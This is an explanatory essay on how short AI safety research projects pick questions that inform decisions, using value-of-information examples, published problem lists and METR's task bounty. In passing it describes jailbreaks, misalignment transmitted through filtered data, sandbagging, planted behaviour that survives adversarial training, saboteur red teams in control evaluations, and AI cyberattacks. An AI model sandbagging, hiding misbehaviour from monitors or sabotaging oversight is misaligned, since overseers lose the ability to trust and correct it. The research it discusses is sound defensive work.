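# How Short AI Safety Research Projects Find Questions That Matter to Decisions

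## Short safety projects and the decisions they might inform

AI safety research is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. The harm might come from misuse, accidents, or a system that pursues aims its developers never intended. AI companies, universities, government institutes and nonprofits do most of this research, often in projects that run for a year or longer. Some programs offer much shorter projects, lasting from a weekend to about four months. Students use these programs to try out the field, and engineers or policy staff use them to move into it. Some organisers and funders also hope the projects will produce answers that somebody can act on.

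The term *sprint-scale project* covers all of these, and means a research project that should produce a result in a weekend to about four months. The choice of question matters a great deal in such projects because there is so little time to correct a bad one. A team with a year can spend two months finding out that it asked the wrong question and still recover, but a team with a weekend has no time to start again. So it matters who picks the question, and how anyone could tell a good choice from a bad one before the work starts.

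### How long the projects last

The shortest format is the hackathon, or sprint, in which small teams work through a weekend and hand in a short report or a prototype. More than 8,700 people have taken part in the sprints of a single nonprofit, according to Apart Research's *About* page. *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI safety talent* (JaimeRV, 2025) describes three stages: a 48-hour hackathon, a "studio" of four to six weeks in which selected participants turn a weekend idea into a research proposal, and a fellowship of four to six months that should end in a conference paper. The longer fellowships exceed sprint scale. Some hackathons also last longer than a weekend. AI Alignment Foundation's *AI Alignment Hackathon* runs for six days, from Monday 7 to Saturday 12 December 2026.

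A fellowship of ten to twelve weeks is closer to a temporary job. MATS, which matches fellows with mentors at labs and nonprofits, scheduled its autumn 2026 cohort for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December, with a stipend of $5,000 a month and another $8,000 a month for computing. AI companies also run their own programs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, takes fellows for four months and wants them to produce a public output, such as a paper, by the end. It had planned six months for its 2025 pilot cohort. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs people with mentors for part-time remote projects that last three months and typically take 5 to 20 hours a week.

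A project's length in weeks can be a poor guide to how much work goes into it. A SPAR participant at the low end, working five hours a week for thirteen weeks, has 65 hours, about a sixth of the 400 hours that a full-time fellow has in ten weeks. Four months of full-time work comes to nearly 700 hours. Working hours limit what a team can find out, but a project that runs for more weeks also finishes later, when some of the decisions it could have informed may already have been made.

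### Where the questions come from

A short project can get its question in four ways. An *open-problem list* is a published collection of research questions that anyone can take up. A *user-supplied question* comes from a lab, an evaluator (an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour), a government or another body that would use the answer. Under a *mentor-set agenda*, the supervising researcher proposes the project or gives the junior person a narrow set of options. A *participant-chosen topic* is one that the people doing the work pick or devise themselves.

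Few programs rely on only one of these sources. The research institute GovAI comes close to free choice. Its fellows carry out an AI governance project "of their choice" with guidance from a supervisor, according to GovAI's *DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2026). SPAR leaves less to the participant, since mentors propose the projects and, as SPAR tells prospective mentors, get help with their own work in return. But the spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects, so applicants still had a good deal of choice. Anthropic's fellowship combines three of the four sources. Mentors pitch ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor. The ideas also have to fit the research priorities of the company, which is itself a likely user of the results.

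Hackathons mix them as well. Outside organisations can commission a weekend on a topic they care about, and JaimeRV lists some that have done so with Apart. The evaluator METR got hundreds of test tasks for AI models, the interpretability company Goodfire had participants try out its tools, and the Cooperative AI Foundation used hackathon results in a report about risks from many AI systems interacting. More often the organisers fix a theme and leave the rest open. Apart and the security lab Abarian set three tracks (Collect, Simulate and Attribute) for Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026), a December weekend on telling autonomous AI agents from human-steered ones. Each team picks one open question within that frame and chooses its own method. The sign-up form for Apart Research's *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026) lists ready-made tracks and has an optional field for the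 question a participant would investigate.

This makes the evidence harder to interpret. If a fellow at a company produces something the company adopts, the credit might belong to the mentor who pitched the idea, the company that knew what it needed, or the fellow who made the pitch workable. The four labels describe who had the most influence over the question, but programs don't divide neatly among them.

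Whoever runs a program also has to make three choices about the work itself. The first is how far participants should choose what to work on rather than defer to someone else's judgement. The second is whether they take on whole research projects or delegated parts, such as finding the literature relevant to a question someone else is answering. The third is how close the topic should be to the mentor's current work. These choices are more independent than one might expect, since a participant can freely choose a topic close to the mentor's current paper, and a mentor can assign a topic that is new to both of them.

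The three choices don't divide neatly between training and useful results. An assigned part of a mentor's existing project can also be good training, because a person who needs a piece of work tends to read it carefully and say what's wrong with it. Participants who choose their own questions and start whole projects on fresh topics can also produce useful results. Someone with ten years in another profession, for example, may see a useful question that no mentor would have thought to assign.

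### What it takes for an answer to matter

A *decision-relevant question* is one for which at least one plausible answer would change what an identifiable person or body does. A question may be fascinating but does not qualify if every plausible answer would leave everyone doing what they do now. If only a wildly unlikely answer would change anything, a short project will almost certainly arrive at a different one. "Policymakers" and "the field" are too broad to count as an identifiable body, because neither makes choices as a unit.

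Five kinds of decision come up again and again in AI safety, and each suggests questions of a different shape:

- A company has to decide whether to release a model. If it plans to publish the weights (the numbers that make up the model, which anyone could then modify), it needs to know whether a few hours of retraining would strip out the model's refusals.
- A company has to decide whether to adopt a safeguard. Does a new filter catch more attacks than the old one, at the same rate of false alarms?
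- An evaluator chooses which tests to run, and should drop one that models can recognise as a test.
- A regulator writing a rule on incident reports has to set a deadline, so it helps to know how long companies usually take to work out what happened.
- A funder with a line of work to renew or cut would like to know whether the method still works on larger models.

The December hackathon on agent attribution starts from a decision of this kind. When an AI agent is involved in a security incident, for example by slipping malicious code into an open-source project, the people responding need to know whether a human is steering it. They can reach a human operator through direct contact, lawyers or diplomats, but an agent acting on its own requires a different response. Apart Research gives the example of a contributor to the code-sharing site GitHub who caught such an attack and assumed that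 a malicious human was closely directing the agent. In fact, the agent belonged to a government authority that was supervising it only loosely. The responder is an identifiable decision-maker, and the question has at least two plausible answers that lead to different steps. It is unclear how much the hackathon can deliver in three days, since the organisers say that no reliable attribution method exists yet.

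A question can pass the test even if nobody can influence the thing it asks about. Cotton Barratt (2017) separates variables worth trying to change, such as the amount of well-directed safety work, from variables that matter only because different values would call for different work. The standing example is *timelines*, meaning how long it will be until AI reaches some very powerful level. Cotton Barratt counts timelines as a bad thing to try to shift. Even so, someone who expects five years should do different work from someone who expects fifty. The comparison comes down to a product:

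ratio of value of work = odds ratio × leverage ratio

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher thinks short timelines are half as likely as long ones, but that a year of well-chosen work would do four times as much good if timelines are short. Work aimed at short timelines then has twice the expected benefit (½ × 4 = 2), even though the researcher thinks long timelines are more likely. A finding that changed either ratio enough would change the researcher's plans.

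A project can be relevant to a decision without having a *named user*, which is a person or organisation that the team knows from the start wants the answer to help it make a choice. The responder in the agent case is not a named user, because it is a type of person and has no deadline for the answer. An example of a named user is a lab that writes to the organisers and says it must pick a filter by March.

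People can also use the same finding in different ways. *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, by Crowley, Scott and colleagues, sets out a typology that is widely used in policy research. *Instrumental use* means that research directly informs a particular decision. *Conceptual use* means that it changes how people think about a problem or its solutions, without being tied to a single decision. *Tactical use* means that people cite research to justify or attack an existing proposal. For example, a company uses a safety study tactically if it cites the study to defend a release it had already decided on, and the study has not changed the release.

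Anthropic's fellowship provides an example of instrumental use. A fellow developed a way to respond quickly to new *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around a model's refusals. Using only a handful of example attacks, the method could block whole classes of similar ones. Anthropic calls the work a key component of its ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter tier of protection for its more dangerous models. The company is describing its own program and has every reason to present it favorably, but it also made the decision, so it should know what went into the safeguards. The example doesn't show whether Anthropic's staff would have found something similar without the fellow.

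Other fellows in the program studied *subliminal learning*. They used a "teacher" model with a preference for owls to generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on those sequences. The student came to prefer owls too. Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after rigorous filtering of the data, though only if both models shared the same base model. The result gave developers a reason to doubt that harmless-looking data from a misaligned model is harmless, though no single decision depended on it. That looks like conceptual use, or at least a basis for it. The use could become instrumental when a lab has to decide whether to train on the output of a model it no longer trusts.

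Crowley and colleagues point out that instrumental use is relatively easy to observe, whereas conceptual use may influence many decisions indirectly. Some scholars they cite doubt that instrumental use is a realistic picture of how research gets used, because research more often shifts perceptions slowly unless a statute requires officials to use it. A count of results that somebody used will therefore miss much conceptual use. But conceptual use is also easy to overstate, because almost any paper can be said to have influenced somebody's thinking. Reports from the programs seldom help to establish what influence a paper had. JaimeRV writes that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have used a method from Apart for detecting *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, but doesn't name any decision that the method informed.

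### Putting a number on an answer

In decision theory, a question's *value of information* is the expected gain from deciding after learning the answer instead of deciding without it. Health economists use this idea to choose which studies to fund. *Value of information analysis for research decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and Knies, 2020) explains that when a health system has a fixed budget and decides under uncertainty, a wrong choice harms people's health, so evidence that makes wrong choices rarer has a value that can be calculated. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two quantities. The expected value of *perfect* information is what a decision-maker would gain by learning the truth about everything uncertain in the problem, and no study can be worth more than this. The expected value of *sample* information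 is what a specific, imperfect study would add, and the study is worth doing if this value exceeds its cost.

For example, suppose a team at a lab uses safeguard A and will keep it unless someone shows that safeguard B is better. The team thinks there is a 30% chance that B is better. Switching would gain 100 units if B is better and lose 100 if it isn't.

Without research, switching has an expected value of 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 100 = −40, so the team stays with A and gains nothing.

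If the team knew for certain which option was better, it would switch to B in the 30% of cases where B is better, gaining 100 each time, and otherwise keep its current plan. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.3 × 100 = 30.

Now take a real study, one that a few people could finish in some weeks. If B is better, the study detects this 80% of the time. If B isn't better, it wrongly favours B 10% of the time. The team switches whenever the study favours B:

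- correct switches: 0.3 × 0.8 × 100 = 24
- mistaken switches: 0.7 × 0.1 × 100 = 7

The study is worth 24 − 7 = 17, a little over half the ceiling, which is respectable for a short project. A result in favour of B would raise the team's confidence in B from 30% to about 77% (0.24 out of 0.31), easily enough to justify the switch.

The study's value depends heavily on its quality. Suppose the same people study the same question for the same decision, but rush the work into a weekend, so that they detect a better B only 60% of the time and raise a false alarm 25% of the time. Correct switches now gain 18 units and mistaken ones lose 17.5, so the study is worth half a unit.

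So far the calculation assumes that the team reads the report before it decides, which short projects often can't count on. If there is only a one-in-four chance that the answer arrives in time and someone on the team reads it, the study's value drops from 17 to about 4. The essay *Timelines to what?* proposes that people who forecast AI should ask when the most important decisions will be made and treat the answer as a range of dates, not a single deadline. Some of those decisions will be made before any given project ends. A lab's safeguards team also has no obligation to read the report, and even judges, who do, may have little time for each one. *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026) describes judging at a three-day Apart sprint in September 2026 that drew 234 entries, where the organisers suggested spending twenty to thirty minutes per report, including written feedback.

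Health economists face this problem too. A review of their methods, *What methods are currently available for incorporating implementation considerations*, found that the most common approach compares four cases, in which information and its uptake are each either perfect or at their current level. An analyst can then ask whether to spend the next pound on more research or on getting people to act on the research. In the safeguard example, a flawless study with a one-in-four chance of reaching the team is worth 7.5, while the ordinary study with a one-in-two chance is worth 8.5. Doubling the chance that the right person reads the report in time therefore adds more value here than removing every error from it, and may take only an email to the safeguards team before the project begins.

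The team's starting opinion matters as much. If the prior chance that B is better were 0.05 instead of 0.3, correct switches after the original study would gain 4 and mistaken ones would lose 9.5. Even after a result in favour of B, the team should think B only about 30% likely to be better, so it should keep A. It would also keep A after the opposite result, so the study is worth nothing, however well and promptly it is done. (Its value isn't negative, because the team can always ignore it.) Perfect information would still be worth 5, so the question still matters to the decision, but it needs a stronger study.

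A result in favour of B from this study could change the team's decision only if the prior is above one in nine. If the prior is above nine in eleven, the team would switch to B even after a result against it, so the study has no value there either. Its value peaks at 35, when the team is split evenly. Someone looking for a question that a short, fairly noisy study can help with should therefore look for decision-makers who are torn, since such a study has little to offer those who are nearly sure.

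Real calculations of this type are rare in AI safety, but *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) makes one for a funder unsure whether powerful AI will come soon or somewhat later. In Cook's model, a funder who moves from near certainty in medium timelines to near certainty in short ones, and changes the spending plan to match, gains 40% in utility. The reverse move gains 20%. Both gains require a much larger change of mind than a few weeks of forecasting work would normally justify, and both figures depend on Cook's best guesses for the model's parameters.

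That dependence on guesses is a general weakness. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge how hard it can be to quantify every uncertainty in a health model, where analysts have data on disease rates and the effects of pollution. A lab estimating how likely safeguard B is to be better may have little more than the hunches of three engineers. In that case the precise figure of 17 is unreliable, but the zero might still be reliable, because if nobody can describe a result that would make the team switch, the study has no value for that decision, whatever numbers the team chooses.

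The calculation mostly leaves out conceptual use because it starts from a fixed choice between safeguards A and B, with known stakes. A project might instead show that both safeguards fail against an attack nobody had considered, or it might lead to a new safeguard, C. To estimate the value of such a finding in advance, the team would have had to include the attack or the new safeguard in its model before anyone had thought of it.

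## The case for published lists of open problems

Experienced researchers tend to have more ideas than time to try them, while newcomers often have the time but don't know what to work on. Anderljung and von Knebel (2024) gave this as their reason for publishing 78 questions in *AI Governance Research Ideas*. GovAI had made much the same case in *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (Anderljung and Carlier, 2021), which collected suggestions from people at the institute to help junior researchers decide where to start.

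The main argument for published lists is that an expert can write down an idea in an hour or so and any number of people can then read it, whereas a mentor can supervise only a few. Readers also don't have to apply for anything. The expert knows things that a newcomer can't easily find out, such as which published tests are full of errors, or which experiment somebody already tried without success. A short study is most useful to a decision-maker who is torn between two options, so it helps to know who is torn. Someone who works alongside a lab's safeguards team may know what that team can't agree on, but a student looking for a weekend project almost certainly doesn't.

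All of this depends on what the experts write down, and lists differ a good deal in that respect.

### What the lists contain

The list that best fits sprint-scale projects covers *evals*, which are tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. In *A long list of open problems and concrete projects in evals*, Hobbhahn and contributors (2025) wanted to include ideas that a newcomer could finish in a few days or weeks, as well as larger ones that could start a PhD. According to Hobbhahn's announcement, *100+ concrete projects and open problems in evals*, more than 20 experts from labs, evaluators, government institutes and universities contributed over four months, though they weren't necessarily speaking for their employers.

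Most entries have a difficulty rating, a time estimate and the name of whoever suggested the idea. One of the easier projects is to improve an existing test, which should take between two days and a month. The reader picks a public test, notes what is wrong with its questions, and writes a rubric for scoring them from 1 to 10. A language model then scores every question. The reader checks some of the best, worst and random scores against their own judgement, revises the rubric until the two agree, and can then use it to generate better questions. These instructions give a beginner a lot of help, although METR's specification for test tasks gives more. A longer project, measuring how far AI has come in automating AI research, should take 3 to 18 months.

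Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* is much looser. The company asked members of its Alignment Science team to describe problems they thought important, sorted the answers into categories, and called the result a "tasting menu". Most entries open with a broad question, such as when a model's written reasoning can be trusted. A few also suggest an experiment. For example, to study how a model's personality affects its behavior, a team could build several models with similar abilities but different personas and compare what they do in the same situations.

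*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) argues that people who make decisions about AI often lack the information to tell whether they need to intervene and which intervention would work, and often lack the technical tools to carry one out. For example, policymakers in several places have taken up the idea of watermarks, hidden signals that mark content as AI-generated, but it isn't clear that current methods would achieve what they want. The paper arranges its problems in a grid, by what a governing body needs to be able to do, such as assess a system or verify a developer's claims about it, and by what it would act on: data, computing hardware, models or deployed systems. A separate table points readers to problems that suit their background, so that a cryptographer and a hardware engineer can start in different places.

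The grant-maker Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas in *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) and planned to spend roughly $40 million on them over five months. The list marks eight areas as favourites and three as areas where applicants would face a high bar. For each area, a companion guide explains why the work matters, lists what a proposal must include and what would be nice to have, and gives some example projects. A proposal for a *control evaluation*, for example, needs a set of realistic tasks and two teams. The blue team designs a system for getting useful work out of AI models that might be trying to sabotage it, and the red team plays the saboteur. The funder wants to know whether the red team can do harm before the blue team shuts it down.

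| List | Question | Method | Difficulty or time | User | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn and contributors | Usually a specific thing to build or test | Often step by step | Both, for most entries | Rarely stated | None |
| Anderljung and Carlier | Several per entry | Often sources and an approach | Occasional remarks | Sometimes implied | None |
| Anthropic | Broad | Some suggested experiments | Not given | AI developers | None |
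| Reuel and colleagues | Examples for each problem | Mostly up to the reader | Relevant expertise only | Decision-makers in AI governance | None |
| Open Philanthropy | Research areas with example projects | Criteria a proposal must meet | Usual length of a grant | The funder, as a buyer of research | For applications only |

### Who is waiting for the answer

Hardly any entry has a named user. Anthropic's list comes closest. It is meant to identify work that outsiders could do now and AI developers would find useful later, and Anthropic is a developer. It also ties some questions to a decision, such as what a company would have to learn before it felt comfortable widely releasing a model that is capable of great harm but generally avoids it in the lab. Someone with a partial answer would know which kind of company to send it to. But Anthropic also warns that it isn't coordinating work on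 these directions or providing research support for them, so researchers have no assurance that anyone there will read what they produce.

Reuel and colleagues identify their users only as a class, take no position on which policies are desirable, and make no claims about whether the tools they describe can be built. These limits are reasonable for a survey of a whole field, but before starting a short project, a team still has to find a particular regulator who is drafting a particular rule, and then judge whether a few weeks would be enough to tell that regulator anything.

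One project on the evals list would have an obvious reader, the AI company whose safety framework it builds on. These frameworks name dangerous capabilities that would call for stricter precautions, but many don't specify a test for those capabilities. Hobbhahn suggests picking one capability, writing down how it could lead to harm, building a test for it, and working out how the results relate to the company's red lines. He rates the project as hard, and allows a week for a bare first version and several months for a proper one. A grant-maker who writes as "cb" suggested a similar project in 2025, getting experts to agree on what score on a hacking test should count as alarming and what should happen next. That could settle a real dispute, but it needs someone senior enough that important people answer their emails.

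The entries closest to a decision are also hard for a beginner, which may not be a coincidence. When a question has an obvious user and a student could answer it in two weeks, the user's own staff have often answered it already.

The only firm date on any of these lists is 15 April 2025, Open Philanthropy's deadline for funding applications, which was unrelated to when anyone needed an answer. Open Philanthropy expected a typical project to last between six months and two years, so a sprint team would have to narrow most of its research areas considerably. Some of the examples are already small enough. Earlier research had found that adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs designed to make it misbehave, failed to remove planted bad behaviour and sometimes made it worse. The guide proposes checking whether this result replicates and holds under small changes to the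 experiment. A team could make initial progress on that in a few weeks, but it would still have to find out for itself which lab was about to rely on adversarial training, and when.

### How quickly entries go out of date

The best-documented case of a list going stale is in *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to work out what computations a neural network performs. Neel Nanda, who works on this at Google DeepMind, had published a list of 200 concrete open problems in the field. In July 2024 Nanda added a note saying that the list was two years old, fairly out of date, and no longer a reliable source of problems worth working on. For example, it didn't mention *sparse autoencoders*, a technique for splitting a model's internal activity into separate features that a person might be able to label.

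A reader who followed the hint and started on sparse autoencoders would soon have needed another note. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy described them as the most widely studied approach to finding features and asked for research on alternatives. DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for them on practical tasks. By the end of that year, the team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models and towards problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

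Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar move. It used to focus on a long-term plan to understand neural networks' mechanisms fully, by breaking models into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now puts more of its effort into research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Part of the reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. This makes it more urgent to develop monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. There are also more immediate incidents to investigate, because AI systems have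 done harmful things, including cyberattacks on real people and systems.

The move makes some questions more relevant to decisions and others less. A short project on whether an internal monitor catches misbehaviour that the model's written reasoning leaves out now has a likely reader at Anthropic, while a project on fully decomposing a small model has lost some of its audience there. Lindsey and Nanda both co-wrote the field's main recent catalogue of problems, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, January 2025), and both of their teams had changed priorities within two years.

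Old questions can also become promising again. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that the field had misread the evidence that networks mix many concepts in each neuron. His preliminary checks on one language model suggested that roughly 90% of what its neurons respond to can be summed up as one main job each. Mowshowitz (2026), in *I Can See Everything*, reviews the reactions, which ranged from declaring interpretability all but solved to calling the work fine. Mowshowitz considers the result an important update but doesn't think it shows that a solution is close. Even so, some of the ambitious questions that two large teams had moved away from look more promising than they did a year ago, so deleting them from a list in 2025 would have been too hasty.

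Dating each entry is the obvious remedy, though it works better for some parts of an entry than for others. One project on the evals list starts from a US government test of how much OpenAI's o1 model could help with biology. The contributor thought the testers had understated o1's abilities by giving it too few tools, and proposed spending a month repeating the test with better ones. Nobody is now deciding whether to release o1, so the result would have lost most of its value. But the suspicion that a test with poor tools makes a model look safer than it is applies just as well to a model released next month. A date on the entry lets a reader tell which of these parts is still useful.

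### When two teams pick the same entry

A public list also makes it more likely that two teams will unknowingly do the same work. In 2025, Jan Betley and Daniel Tan, two of the researchers who discovered *emergent misalignment*, published a list of follow-up ideas. They had found that training a model on the narrow task of writing insecure code made it misbehave much more broadly. They chose not to track who was working on what, since they thought most of the problems were so open-ended that separate groups probably wouldn't repeat each other's work. They also planned to try some of the ideas themselves and didn't yet know which.

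Whether that matters depends on how good the studies are. In the safeguard example, the careful study was worth 17 units to the lab. Suppose a second team runs the same study independently. The lab should then switch to safeguard B only if both results favour it, and the two studies together are worth

0.3 × 0.8² × 100 − 0.7 × 0.1² × 100 = 19.2 − 0.7 = 18.5

The second team has added 1.5 units, when it might have added 17 by taking a different question of the same kind. The rushed weekend version was worth only half a unit by itself. Two of those are worth

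0.3 × 0.6² × 100 − 0.7 × 0.25² × 100 = 10.8 − 4.4 = 6.4

or about thirteen times as much as one. So duplication is a serious waste among good ten-week projects but can be a real help among weekend ones, where a single result is too shaky to act on. The sums assume that the teams make independent mistakes. Two teams that follow the same suggested method from the same entry may well make the same one. Somebody also has to find both reports and compare them.

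List-makers have tried to reduce unhelpful duplication by getting people to talk to each other. Anderljung and Carlier gave an email address and asked to hear even from people who meant to work alone. The evals list goes further, because anybody can comment on it and several entries name people already working on the problem. For example, a contributor called Teun was running experiments on sandbagging and invited readers to join. Elsewhere, the contributors don't mind some repetition. In one entry, they ask people to adapt existing tests to Inspect, the UK government's software for running evals. They suggest checking first whether somebody else has started, but add that several good versions of the same test would do no harm.

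These arrangements rely on the contacts having time to reply, and Hobbhahn warns that they may not. They also make the list take up more of the experts' time, since answering twenty emails about an idea takes much longer than the hour spent writing it down.

### What the list-makers know, and what they leave out

Open Philanthropy says its 21 research areas are biased towards subjects its grant evaluators know, and it doesn't present them as the most important directions in the field. Barnard and Robertson's *AI governance and strategy* likewise focuses on the questions that seem most important to Barnard personally, though it borrows from other people's lists to get nearer to a consensus. Borrowing helps less if those lists come from people with similar training. Arb Research tried to include early, hard-to-describe work in its yearly survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*,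 but admits that it mostly failed and ended up with problems on which people can already write papers.

This bias is partly useful, because newcomers consult an expert's list for what the expert knows, and a list that covered everything evenly would help them less in choosing. The bias does more damage when contributors lack knowledge about users. Researchers compiled all of these lists, and even Reuel and colleagues, who start from what decision-makers lack, are mostly based at universities and research organisations. An official who has to set a reporting deadline by June may have an excellent question for a short project, but it will reach a list only if a contributor happens to have talked to that official.

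Another reason for caution is that experts tend to publish the ideas they aren't pursuing. Anthropic says it would like to see progress on many of its directions but lacks the capacity to invest in them. Two contributors to the evals list offer ten possible tests of how well AI models run quick experiments, which their group had collected and then dropped because other things were more important. They still think the tests would be worth building, and they may be right. Leading researchers have little time, so an idea they set aside can still be better than anything a beginner would come up with. But setting it aside suggests that their own organisation didn't need the result for a decision, because otherwise it would probably have found somebody to do the work.

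### What became of the entries

The case for lists would be much stronger with an example of an entry that led to a project that changed a decision. There appears to be no public record of one for any of the lists described here. GovAI's 2021 list, by Anderljung and Carlier, came with a form for people who wanted to take up an idea. When it was published, a reader commented asking to hear later how many people had filled in the form and how much good work had followed. The reply expressed hope that the list would be helpful but gave no figures.

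The closest candidates are weak evidence that published lists lead to projects. Several entries in *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* dealt with computing power as a lever for governing AI, and a September 2021 series of posts, *Transformative AI and Compute*, linked to it. The author might have found a question there or might have been recommending further reading. On the evals list, Hobbhahn and contributors cite SWE-Lancer, which tests models on real freelance programming jobs, beside an entry on whether an AI agent could earn money on a freelance marketplace. They cite Vending-Bench beside an entry on whether an agent could run a simple online business. Both benchmarks address almost exactly the question in the entry, but the list presents them as existing work by other people. They show that the contributors picked questions worth asking, but not that anyone got a question from the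 list.

Apollo Research's interpretability team gave the most favourable testimony. It published its own project ideas in 2024 because Nanda's had become dated, and wrote that earlier lists, including Nanda's, had been very useful to people breaking into the field. The team was in a good position to know this, but it did not say whether the lists had also led people to answer questions that somebody needed answered.

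## The case for questions supplied by labs, evaluators and governments

Few questions on published lists have a named user, so a team that picks a question from a list usually still has to find someone who wants the result. A program can skip that search by getting its question from a user.

The main argument for taking questions from labs, evaluators and governments is that they know more about their own decisions than outsiders do. They know which questions they have already answered. If a lab privately compared two filters in March, a student who publishes the same comparison in June tells the lab nothing new. These users also know when they will decide, which outsiders often learn only afterwards, and what form an answer has to take. An evaluator that runs its tests automatically can't do much with a paper about a test until someone turns the test into working code. An official with a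 meeting in a few days may need two pages rather than forty.

A lab that asked for a study is much more likely to read it in time, so the request adds value without any improvement in the research. It is also some evidence that the lab is torn between its options, since people don't usually ask for help with a choice they have already made. (They sometimes do, for worse reasons.)

All of this assumes that users can say clearly what they want. METR did so in unusual detail when it set out to buy test tasks from the public.

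### METR's task bounty

METR tests whether AI agents could do dangerous things without human help. METR's *Resources*, a guide to its early tests, reports that they included few tasks, especially hard ones, and that the tasks had little connection to the specific steps by which an AI system might cause harm. METR wanted outsiders to help fill these gaps, and its *Bounty* set out what it would pay for.

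A task here is work that an agent attempts alone on a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer. The agent gets a written prompt and any files it needs, works by running code or typing commands, and submits a result, which is scored from 0 to 1. METR wanted tasks that would take a human professional at least two hours, preferably six or more, and in some cases over twenty. The solution shouldn't be online, because a model might have memorised it in training. Scores should reflect partial success, and an agent shouldn't be able to pass by guessing yes or no.

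An outsider would probably not have thought of some of METR's requirements. METR asked for tasks that would be difficult for agents in different ways. If every task depended on browsing the web, a small improvement in browsing could raise all the scores at once, and METR would lose the gradual measure it was trying to build. It also wanted much of the difficulty to come from mundane problems, such as messy data or a broken Python installation. It preferred tasks like getting a model to run on a particular server to scenarios in which the agent blackmails someone to escape, which a newcomer asked to test for dangerous AI might well have invented.

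Contributors could stop at any of three stages. The last column gives Apart Research's counts for the Code Red Hackathon, which Apart and METR ran from 22 to 24 March 2024.

| Stage | What the contributor hands in | Pay in early 2024 | Code Red total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | A task, or a kind of task, that METR hadn't considered | $20, as a 10% chance of $200, if METR develops it | 230 |
| Specification | The prompt, the resources, the steps with a time estimate, and the scoring | $200 | 108 |
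| Implementation | Working code, with documentation and a test by another person | Three times what a professional would cost, plus a possible bonus | 28 |

In METR's example of the top rate, a task that would take ten hours of work by a $100-an-hour software engineer had a base price of $3,000. It might earn another 50%, for a total of $4,500, if it measured something important and was easy to run. METR later simplified the rule to at least $300 for each hour a professional would need, excluding time spent waiting for a computer and paying less for repeated steps.

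Quality checks were a large part of the work. An agent can fail because a file is missing or the instructions are ambiguous, and it can succeed through a loophole that the task's author never noticed. Neither result is evidence of its ability. So METR normally required a trial run by someone who knew the field, hadn't written the task and had seen only the prompt. METR's *Quality Assurance* has the tester work at a normal pace with a clock running, note progress about every half hour, and pause the clock during breaks or while a long program runs. The tester then reports anything confusing. METR made an exception for tasks with a track record, such as a homework assignment that the task's author had once completed. For very long tasks, the tester could read the materials, describe an approach and take hints to finish faster.

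At Code Red, participants could attend office hours with METR staff and choose an idea from METR's database instead of inventing one. Apart Research estimated that writing a task's specification would take two to six hours and implementing it another six to twelve, not counting the trial run. A ten-hour task would therefore take 18 to 28 hours including the trial run, which a team could manage in a weekend if it slept little or, as Apart advised, started early. A twenty-hour task, the kind METR most wanted, would hardly fit. This may partly explain why teams produced only about a quarter as many implementations as specifications.

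### What METR got for its money

Apart Research has since described the collaboration as producing "hundreds of Tasks for METR". Its earlier breakdown lists 28 implementations from the 168 participants, so the description is true only if ideas and specifications count as tasks. An evaluator can find an idea useful but can't test a model with it until someone implements it.

METR doesn't seem to have published how many of the 28 it accepted, or how many bounty tasks entered its test suite overall, but its spending gives a rough idea. The *Introduction* to its guide for task developers puts total payments at over $100,000. At $300 an hour, $100,000 buys about 333 hours of tasks, or roughly 33 tasks of ten hours each. The number would be higher if most tasks were short, and lower after subtracting bonuses and payments for specifications. The bounty probably bought dozens of tasks, which is a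 real contribution for an organisation short of hard tests.

At least one task from an outside contributor was used in a result that people use. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, abstractapplic (2025) describes contributing a task to HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks. METR then used the task in a paper measuring how long a task AI systems can complete, based on how long it takes a human. METR's Thomas Kwa replied to the post that high-quality tasks are very expensive to create from scratch. He said METR had already spent over $150,000 and had made about as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable.

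The same post points to a flaw in the bounty. None of METR's own human testers had finished abstractapplic's task, so the main evidence of its length was the number of hours that abstractapplic's tester reported. abstractapplic had to recruit that tester, and both earned more if the tester reported more hours. abstractapplic trusted the tester but was uneasy about the incentive. METR's rules did let METR set the final estimate. The first version of the post, which abstractapplic revised substantially after METR's researchers replied, reported that rerunning the analysis without any estimated times barely changed the main trend. So the flaw may have done little damage to the paper. But a user that pays more for longer reported times should have them measured by someone who doesn't benefit from a higher number.

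Contributors also gave up some control over their work. METR didn't want tasks or solutions on the public web, and Safe AI Lausanne, which ran a local site for Code Red, had participants sign an agreement on intellectual property and data security. A student who hoped to leave the weekend with a public piece of work can therefore show even an excellent task to hardly anyone. In the comments under the bounty announcement, one puzzle designer declined to sell an unreleased puzzle on METR's terms, saying it would be too sad to use something made for people solely to test language models, but offered to make new puzzles to order.

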